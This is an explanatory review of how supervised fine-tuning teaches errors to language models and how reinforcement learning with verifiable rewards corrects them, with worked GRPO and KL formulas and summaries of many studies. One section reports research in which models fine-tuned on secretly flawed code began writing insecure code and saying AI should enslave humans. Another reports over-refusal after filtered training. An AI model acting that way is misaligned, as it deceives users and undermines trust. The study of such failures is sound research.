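# Correcting errors learned during supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in language and multimodal models

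## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and learned errors

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes last, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text and answer in text, go through much the same stages.

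SFT is a large part of how a text predictor becomes a model that answers questions. The model also learns the faults in its training examples, and it can learn a pattern that all of them share by coincidence as a fixed rule. RL on tasks with checkable answers is one way to correct such errors afterwards. How well it works depends on the mechanics of both kinds of training, which are simple enough to work through by hand.

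### What each stage changes

The Allen Institute for AI has published the data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) for its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can study each stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then training on long documents. These stages are followed by SFT, preference tuning (which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, the stages before SFT took about 47 days and the rest took about nine. Its scores after SFT, preference tuning and RL were as follows.

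| Test | SFT | Preference tuning | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instruction following) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

RL roughly doubled the score on instruction following, one of the skills it trained directly. Recall of facts ended about two points lower than after SFT. This small drop is probably real, since repeated runs of this test typically differ by only about 0.16 points. Each stage builds on the previous one, so each column shows what a stage added, not what it could do alone.

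*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on RL, offers a rough division in which SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL against a program teaches judgment. For correcting errors, it is more useful to distinguish training methods by where their answers come from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls training "off-policy" when it uses answers from outside, as SFT does, and "on-policy" when it uses answers sampled from the current model. Outside answers can show the model something it would almost never write. The model's own answers rarely do this, but they contain the mistakes it actually makes, so training can act on those mistakes directly.

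### The SFT loss

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define the loss, the quantity that SFT minimizes, as an average over all the training examples. A single example contributes

$$\ell(x, y) = -\ln \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \ln \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the example answer, and each π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to one of those tokens, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.1 adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, to the loss, while a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11. Training lowers the loss by making the example's tokens more probable.

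The formula has no term for truth, so a wrong date or a stock phrase enters the sum in the same way as a correct date. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports this problem in the synthetic training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Examples mentioning a date cutoff (the date at which a model's training text ends) were associated with models that invented cutoffs and opened their answers with "As an AI language model...". The developers filtered these examples out based on that correlation, without a controlled test. To keep wrong answers out of the mathematics data, they also sampled five solutions to each synthetic problem and kept only problems on which a majority agreed. A mistake that the solving model makes most of the time would still pass that filter.

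A model can also learn the wrong rule from correct examples. Suppose every example from a card game counts the king as 10, and every prompt includes this rule. A model that reads the king's value from the prompt and a model that always uses 10 can reach exactly the same loss, so the examples don't determine which of the two SFT will produce.

Yu and colleagues list overfitting, limited generalization and "exposure bias" among the known limits of plain SFT. Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. During SFT, the model always continues from the earlier text of a training example, which is usually correct. In use, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes, and SFT has given it little training in recovering from them.

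### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

RL needs a score for each answer. In RL with verifiable rewards, the score comes from a verifier, which is a program or rule that compares the answer with a known solution, runs code against tests, or evaluates an equation. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Each answer the model produces for scoring is called a rollout.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way of turning such rewards into changes in the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), at first with rewards from a learned scoring model and not from a verifier. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, takes their average reward as the expectation, and computes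 for each rollout an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in rollout i gets the same advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative advantage. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability.

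If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2×6)/8, about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If only one of the eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

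If all eight responses are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a tidy result about this. For right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving aside the cap and any penalty terms, the first update on a prompt is

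$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where k is the number of correct rollouts, and s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average directions in which the weights would have to move to make the correct and the wrong rollouts more likely. The strength of the signal is therefore the group's own disagreement. It peaks when half the rollouts are right and vanishes when the group is unanimous.

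A model that has thoroughly learned an error rarely answers correctly, so unanimous failure is a practical concern. If the model answers correctly with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous, either all right or all wrong, with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, this probability is 66% at p = 5% and 92% at p = 1%. Sampling 64 rollouts, as DeepSeek did, lowers the second figure to about 53%, but no group size helps at p = 0. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of them would yield no signal at a group size of eight.

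One common response, proposed in *DAPO* (2025), is to drop every prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and keep sampling until the batch is full. Every prompt left in the batch then has both right and wrong answers to compare. However, the model learns nothing from the dropped prompts, including any that it always gets wrong.

### KL divergence

RL can also change a model in ways nobody intended. The original form of GRPO therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint from which RL started. The measure of movement is the KL divergence:

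$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so DeepSeek estimated the divergence token by token from the rollouts and gave it a weight of 0.04.

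When RL is meant to remove an error, the reference model usually contains that error. The penalty for diverging from the reference model then helps preserve abilities that training should leave alone, but it also discourages the model from correcting the error.

### Four kinds of learned error

A learned error is a fault that a model acquires in training, so unlike a random slip, it recurs on similar inputs. Four kinds are common.

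- A false fact. The model states something untrue because its examples did.
- A rule applied where it does not hold. The model learned something correct for its training cases and carries on with it after the case has changed, for instance by counting a king as 10 when the prompt gives its value as 13.
- An imitated manner of reasoning. The answer has the look of careful work, with phrases such as "let me check that", but the check tests nothing and the conclusion does not depend on it.
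- An unwanted behaviour. This is a matter of conduct more than content: a stock disclaimer, flattery, padding.

Different kinds of learned error can share a source. OLMo 2's date-cutoff examples, for instance, were associated with both a false fact and an unwanted behaviour. Some kinds are easier for a verifier to catch than others. A program that checks only the final answer will penalise a false fact or a misapplied rule if the task depends on it, but it will give full reward to a correct answthat follows an empty check or a needless disclaimer.

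Some errors in a fine-tuned model predate the fine-tuning. For example, a vision-language model shown an edited photograph of a five-legged dog may well answer that it has four legs, even if no SFT example mentioned legs. Its pretraining data contain many four-legged dogs, and the model follows the resulting expectation, called a prior, despite the evidence in the image. The obvious way to tell a prior from an error that SFT introduced is to test whether the checkpoint from just before SFT makes the same error.

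In practice, it is harder to separate what a model learned during SFT from what it learned earlier. SFT can strengthen a weak prior, and the stage before SFT now often includes SFT-like material. For example, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that midtraining is meant to prepare a model for RL by instilling habits, such as checking and backtracking, that RL will later amplify. A base model can therefore start SFT with habits that look like products of SFT.

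### GeneralPoints

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) introduces GeneralPoints, a card game well suited to studying a misapplied rule. The model receives four playing cards, as text or as a picture, and has to write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card's value exactly once. An ace counts as 1. The prompt states the values of the face cards. J, Q and K all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the changed test. A solver confirms beforehand that each hand has a solution. GeneralPoints builds on Points24, a game from *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that did not guarantee a solution for every hand.

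Under the training rule, the hand A, 3, K, 6 has the values 1, 3, 10 and 6, and one solution is (10 × 3 − 6) × 1 = 24. Under the changed rule, the values are 1, 3, 13 and 6. The first solution is now invalid because the hand has no 10, but (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 works. A model that has learned to always count a king as 10 will keep giving the first equation, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong answer under the changed rule.

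The reward depends on the type of error. A correct equation earns 5. A legal equation that misses 24 earns −1, an equation with a number not on the cards earns −2, and any other illegal equation earns −3. The model gets up to five attempts at a hand, with the verifier's verdict added to the prompt after each. Running out of attempts also earns −1. Under the changed rule, the stale equation above earns −2. A model that correctly reads the king as 13 but answers (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which equals 34, earns −1.

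A model can score low on the changed test because it still applies the old rule or because it makes arithmetic mistakes with unfamiliar numbers. Chu and colleagues required at least one face card in every changed hand, which forces calculations with card values above 10 that did not appear in training, so some failures may be arithmetic mistakes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) adds tests in which all the face cards count as 5, or all as 7, and these change the rule without introducing larger numbers. In the prompts that Chu and colleagues print for the changed rule, the instructions give the new values, but the answer template still says that J, Q and K count as 10. If the experiments used that wording, the conflicting prompt is partly responsible for answers that still count face cards as 10.

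In-distribution test cases resemble the training cases, while out-of-distribution cases differ from them in a stated way. In this game, a hand that the model has never seen is still in-distribution if the king counts as 10, but out-of-distribution if the king counts as 13, because the rule has changed. Chu and colleagues also trained on black suits and tested on red ones, which changes the cards' appearance but not the rule. In their experiments, which used PPO, RL improved scores on the changed rule, while further SFT lowered them. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) complicates that contrast by tracking scores across successive SFT checkpoints. No in-distribution test could have exposed the error, because as long as kings count as 10, a model that ignores the stated rule can score as well as one that applies it.

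## How supervised fine-tuning teaches errors and how to trace them

In GeneralPoints, the experimenters know where the error comes from because they chose the rule that the model learned too rigidly. Developers who find a fault in an ordinary fine-tuned model have only the wrong answers, a large set of training examples and perhaps a few saved checkpoints. Controlled experiments can help them narrow the search for the cause by linking kinds of SFT data to specific errors. The kinds with the best evidence are facts that the base model (the model before SFT) did not know, reasoning copied from another model, and harmful answers on one narrow subject.

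### Facts the base model does not know

True statements in SFT data can make a model give false answers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using short questions based on Wikipedia, such as what a country's capital is. They asked the base model each question under many prompts, and counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts left out of training.

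Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% in the first pass or two through the data, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 percentage points while the model memorized the unknown facts. A model fine-tuned only on known facts ended at about 96%, so the drop came from the unknown facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

This has two main explanations. The behavioural one is that every SFT example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. The other is interference, in which storing a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things. To separate the two, Kaplan and colleagues invented place names and assigned each to a country. They built some names from pieces of real ones (Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena") and used random identifiers for others. Training on a million facts about name-like places lowered the model's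 accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million facts about random identifiers lowered it by at most four.

They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces of an identifier. With 10,000 new facts for each kind of name, the loss increased with the similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities.

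| Invented names | Similarity to real cities in the base model | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Built wholly from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues account for this with a simplified model of memory. One training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

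$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{new}} - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the two k vectors are the model's representations of the new and old subjects. The vectors u_y and u_new are the output directions for answer y and for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the representations of Bergadena and Milan. After enough training steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy". The formula predicts the order of the rows in the table, but not the size of each loss.

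If this is right, limiting the change in the model's outputs should protect the old facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding a KL penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of a snapshot from early in fine-tuning. The loss on old facts shrank from about 15 points to about two, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. A penalty on changes to the weights did not work nearly as well.

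The effect was smaller with ordinary instruction data. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training and 79.5% after SFT on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. With the KL penalty, it ended at 85.2%. The peak across the runs was 86.9%.

These experiments are good evidence that interference makes the model lose answers it used to give. They are weaker evidence against the behavioural explanation, because the test set had no questions whose answers the model never knew, and a habit of bluffing would show up mostly on those.

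Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested that side of the problem in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 example answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-written dataset, and had a stronger model split each into claims and write five questions about every factual claim. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if the base model gave a supporting answer to at least two questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About 79% of the factual claims passed. The stronger model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

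After SFT on the rewritten data, the share of the model's claims that a fact-checking system could support rose from 76.6% to 84.2% on WildHalu, a test covering many kinds of entity, and from 36.0% to 56.2% on short biographies. Much of the gain came from refusing to answer. The model refused 252 of 500 biography requests, compared with four after ordinary SFT, and its supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Judging by the percentages, unsupported claims fell further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. In tests that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, the new model identified more of the unanswerable ones but also had the highest rate of false refusals.

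A second experiment comes closer to isolating the cause. Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. The base model knew all the factual claims in the answers in the first set, half in the second and none in the third. The resulting models refused 214, 13 and 4 biography requests. Only the model trained entirely on familiar claims learned to refuse often. The other two had been trained on answers that asserted unfamiliar things, and they learned to make unfamiliar claims themselves.

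The share of supported claims in biographies was 51.8% when the training set contained only known claims, 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Most of the drop therefore appeared with the half-known set. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the answers in the three training sets also differed in length. Still, the two papers together suggest that training on unfamiliar facts overwrites some of the model's knowledge and also teaches it to assert things it never knew.

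Becker and colleagues also tried to limit the training data to what the model knows by training it on its own answers, but the supported share on WildHalu was 73.0%, lower than the 76.6% for ordinary SFT. The model's answers included false claims that had not been filtered out.

### Copied reasoning

SFT can teach a model to write "I double-check my work" without teaching it to check anything. A check is useful only if it could fail, and *OpenVLThinker* (Deng, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes a good example from its vision-language model. The sides of a triangle are 9x, 4x + 5 and 6x + 3. The model takes the triangle to be equilateral, uses the first two sides to find x = 1, and then confirms that the third side is also 9. If it had misread the problem, the third side would probably not have matched.

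Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, argue that supervised fine-tuning can teach models "pseudo reasoning paths". They built VLAA-Thinking, a dataset for teaching vision-language models to reason. For most of the images, GPT-4o wrote a description, and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, used it to answer a question. GPT-3.5 then removed phrases that revealed the use of a caption, and another model filtered out wrong answers. The finished examples read as if DeepSeek-R1 had seen the image, although it had worked only from the description.

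They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on different amounts of this material and averaged its scores over six tests of visual mathematics and logic. "Aha moments" are remarks such as "wait" or "I should check" in the middle of an answer.

| SFT data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 25,000 examples without aha moments | 21.6 |
| 55,000 examples, all with aha moments | 21.3 |
| 126,000 examples without aha moments | 12.7 |

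Every version of SFT made the model much worse, and the largest dataset harmed it most. Chen and colleagues particularly blame the copied aha moments, but their own table gives little support for that, because the 25,000 examples without aha moments did as much harm as the 55,000 with them. A likelier cause seems to be that the reasoning in all the examples was written by a different model from a second-hand description.

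The damage also persisted after RL. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, each with and without prior SFT on 25,000 examples. The instruction-tuned version averaged 32.5 after GRPO alone but 19.8 after SFT and then GRPO, below its original score of 28.8. The base version scored 30.7 and 25.7, respectively. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, SFT on as few as 5,000 examples lowered the result of later GRPO.

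In that training, the 3B model with 10,000 SFT examples began RL with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the model without them. By the end, the model with SFT had reached about 0.35 and the model without it had reached about 0.5. A developer who judged the SFT by the reward at the start of RL would have picked the wrong model. However, the GRPO runs without SFT lasted only 49 steps, and much longer training might narrow the gap.

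Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the reflections more directly by editing one dataset and comparing the results. In a similar pipeline, a small model captioned the images and a text-only version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from the captions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.5% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, before further training. After SFT on the unedited reasoning, it scored 48.4%, and its answers became longer and more repetitive. Dropping examples of more than 500 words raised the score to 55.0%. Cutting off the reasoning at phrases such as "Wait" and "But wait" while keeping the final answer raised it to 62.5%.

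So removing the repeated reflections recovered 14 of the 20 lost points. Some of this gain may come from shorter length alone, because Deng and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens in testing, and a model that keeps reconsidering can reach the limit before it answers. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of empty reflection from that of wordiness, but someone cleaning up an SFT dataset would remove the repeated reflections in either case.

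Fine-tuning on even the edited data left the model six points below its starting score. GRPO with a reward for correct final answers then raised its score to 65.6%. Deng and colleagues used this model to write 5,000 new examples, fine-tuned the original model on them, and applied GRPO again, which gave 69.4%. Unlike the earlier ones, these examples came from a model that could see the images, so the second round both replaced the faulty data and added more RL.

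The edited model still occasionally wrote "But wait", although no example in its SFT data contained the phrase. Deng and colleagues note that Qwen models sometimes do this without such training, so the behavior may predate the SFT.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples can cause errors that do not resemble the training data, unlike the errors caused by unfamiliar facts and borrowed reasoning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave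 humans.

On selected questions, 20% of its answers were harmful in this way, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. A second model graded the answers for harm, so the percentages depend on its grading and on the questions chosen, but the difference from zero is large.

The control experiments show how hard it would be to predict this from the data. Training on secure code in the same format had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The answers in that second control were the same, token for token, and only the requests differed, so a developer who read only the answers could not tell the two datasets apart. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent implied by the examples, which is malicious when an assistant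 secretly hands over flawed code and helpful when it supplies a flawed example on request.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Betley and colleagues found it after training on number sequences that a model had produced under instructions to be evil, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 appeared often. Other researchers they cite found it after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of cheating on tasks. In the number experiment, harmful answers were most common when the test question had the same format as the training data. The insecure-code models also gave harmful answers more often when asked to answer inside a Python template. Tests for this kind of error should therefore include unrelated questions in the format of the SFT data as well as in plain conversation.

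Betley and colleagues also tracked the error during training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure or insecure code and testing it every 10 steps. Besides sampling answers, they measured the probability that the model assigned to harmful options in multiple-choice questions, which can reveal a shift before any harmful answer is sampled. The models trained on secure and insecure code differed on this measure after about 40 steps. They already differed on the coding task by then, and the insecure models kept improving at that task afterwards, so stopping early would not have produced a model that wrote insecure code competently but otherwise behaved well.

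The effect does not seem to depend on the extensive safety training that commercial models go through. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the corresponding base model, which had none of that training, and it also gave harmful answers.

### Tracing an error through the checkpoints

A developer can find where an error entered by running the same cases on the base model, several SFT checkpoints and the final model. Some cases should differ from the training data, because performance on tasks with changed rules can decline during SFT while in-distribution scores are still rising. Wording each case in more than one way also helps, because a model can overfit to a single prompt template. If the base model already makes an error, such as giving the number of legs an animal usually has instead of counting the legs in the image, SFT did not introduce it.

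The base model needs help to take the test because it has had no training in following instructions and may continue the text of a question instead of answering it. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave base models a few worked examples in the prompt, only to teach them the answer format. Betley and colleagues found that after SFT on code, their base model answered every question with code, so they had to embed the questions in a small web application.

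Each case needs many sampled answers. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 2%, 100 samples will include a right answer about 87% of the time, compared with 2% for a single sample. If 100 samples contain no right answer, p is probably below 3%, though it need not be zero. The difference between a low p and zero matters for repair because GRPO gets no signal from a prompt on which every rollout fails. If p falls from 60% to 5% between two checkpoints, RL still has some right answers to reinforce, but it may have none if p falls to zero.

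The results then go into a table that follows each question from stage to stage. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide an early example in *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*. They had Meta's Llama 2 7B write reasoning for questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the right answer, and then applied PPO. The model received a negative reward for a wrong final answer and, for a right one, either a fixed reward or the score of a learned reward model, whichever was higher. The table gives the number of test questions with each sequence of results on three of their datasets. AddSub and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge.

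| Base model | After SFT | After RL | AddSub | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 5 | 75 | 261 |
| right | wrong | right | 59 | 19 | 45 |
| wrong | right | right | 3 | 28 | 101 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 25 | 44 | 47 |
| right | right | wrong | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 1 | 18 | 76 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 26 | 97 | 101 |

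Feng and colleagues highlight AddSub, where they report that RL corrected 59 errors introduced by SFT and added none. That column cannot be right. In it, the model answers only eight of 119 questions correctly after SFT, or 6.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 65.55% accuracy at that point, which means 78 right answers and only 41 errors for RL to correct.

The table's columns for the other six datasets do match the reported accuracies, and they show a more modest effect. Across these datasets, SFT introduced 280 errors, and RL corrected 140 of them. RL also corrected 257 of the 685 errors that the model was already making before SFT, but it introduced errors in 154 answers that had been right after SFT. Overall, RL corrected more errors than it introduced, but it left half of the errors from SFT in place.

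The StrategyQA results show why the table has to track individual questions. SFT lowered overall accuracy only from 61.3% to 60.8%, but 121 answers went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues argue that such changes should not cancel out, since remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another.

But a model that guesses will also switch between right and wrong, and on yes-or-no questions it will do so often. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

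$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1 - a_{\text{pre}})(1 - a_{\text{post}})}{k - 1}$$

where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options. For StrategyQA, this gives 0.387 × 0.392, or about 15% of the 687 questions. That is 104 of the 121 apparent losses, which leaves only about 17 to blame on SFT. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random, and that its guesses before and after training are unrelated. Real models probably repeat many of their guesses, so the true number of losses is likely to be higher than 17. It is still a good deal less alarming than 121. On SVAMP, where the answer is a number and guessing rarely works, the correction hardly applies. There SFT introduced 37 errors, and RL corrected 19 of them while spoiling 19 other answers.

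Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses, the largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics.

Comparing two checkpoints can also mislead, because a model can gain and lose correct answers throughout training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 fine-tuned reasoning models with the models they came from. Averaged over three tests, the questions that the earlier model answered correctly and the fine-tuned model got wrong made up between 6.1% and 16.0% of all questions, depending on the model, although most of the fine-tuned models scored higher overall. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, for example, improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems, yet 9.2% of the problems in the set went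 from right to wrong.

Li and colleagues then trained several Qwen models with SFT or GRPO and saved eight checkpoints from each run. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the models answered between 6.4% and 29.8% of the questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last one. The highest figure, 56.1%, comes from GPQA-Diamond, a test with four options per question, and guessing explains most of it. A model that chose at random at eight checkpoints would pick the right option at least once on 90% of the questions. All these tests used the model's single most likely answer, which a small shift in probabilities can change. Sampling repeatedly at each checkpoint gives a more stable measurement.

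The measured effect of each training stage also depends on what counts as an error. Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model after SFT, preference tuning and RL. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%, while refusals rose from nine to 200 and then 229. On WildHalu, the share of supported claims barely changed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows other model families through the same stages but counts only high-confidence errors, which the later stages multiplied by up to 13.7. The two findings are compatible because a model can make fewer false claims but assign higher confidence to those it makes. A tracing table should therefore record refusals and confidence separately from right and wrong answers.

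### What tracing leaves open

The table can show at which stage an error appeared, but not what in that stage caused it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B failed to recall information 194 times in 400 tests as a base model, 58 times after SFT, 49 after preference tuning and 48 after RL. Nearly all the improvement coincides with SFT, but the paper treats these comparisons as observational because each stage changed the data and the training method together.

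The only way to confirm what caused an error is to train again with one thing changed. Kaplan and colleagues trained without the unknown facts, Deng and colleagues without the reflections, and Betley and colleagues with the same code but different requests. A developer who suspects certain examples can likewise repeat SFT without them and see whether the error goes away.

Later stages make errors harder to trace, because each starts from the model the previous one produced. An error that appears during RL may come from RL itself, or RL may have amplified something from SFT that was too rare to notice. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either preference tuning or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. This separates the effect of a stage from the effect of its position, but it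 requires several training runs, which few developers of large models could afford at full scale.

Wrong answers also do not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues point out that their measure may reflect a failure to retrieve an answer that is still stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model had perfect internal knowledge of an answer but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. Sampling can therefore show that an answer is still available, but not that it is gone.

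One partial remedy is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that, in one run of RL on coding tasks starting from an Olmo 3 base model, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while a probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. The information was probably still present in the model, which had become worse at using it.

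## Choosing between more supervised training and reinforcement learning

A developer who has traced an error could write correct answers to the questions the model gets wrong and fine-tune on them. This costs less than RL, needs no verifier, and can teach an answer the model would never have produced by itself. The main arguments for RL are that supplied corrections do not match the mistakes the model makes, that RL acts on wrong answers more precisely, and that it does less damage to other abilities. The third argument has the best evidence, although this benefit seems to come more from the training data than from RL itself.

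### Supplied mistakes and the model's own mistakes

Perfect example answers give a model no practice in recovering from mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to add some mistakes to the training data. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using step-by-step multiplication of four-digit numbers and 4 × 4 Sudoku grids. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The loss excluded the wrong steps, so the models were trained to flag and correct errors but not to make them.

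The inserted errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues studied the mistakes of models fine-tuned on clean solutions and wrote a program to imitate them, for instance by dropping a carry in an addition. They then collected 100 solutions with real multiplication errors and generated 10,000 imitations for each. The exact error appeared among the imitations for 95% to 99% of the solutions, depending on the model.

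The training still achieved little. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after either an inserted error or a real one and let the trained models continue. In Sudoku, Qwen detected 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the real ones. In multiplication, Gemma detected 83% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the real ones. The highest detection rate for real errors was Qwen's 78% in multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the same wrong step.

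Wu and colleagues attribute this to context. A model makes a given error at particular points, while the program inserted errors at random points. A likely explanation is that the model would usually get a randomly chosen step right, so an inserted error conflicts with the model's own calculation. A real error occurs where that calculation goes wrong, so repeating the calculation gives the same wrong number.

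The "real" errors came from a twin model trained on clean solutions, so they only approximated the tested model's own errors. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of SFT fails, but it had no RL run for comparison, so it doesn't show whether RL would have worked on such small models.

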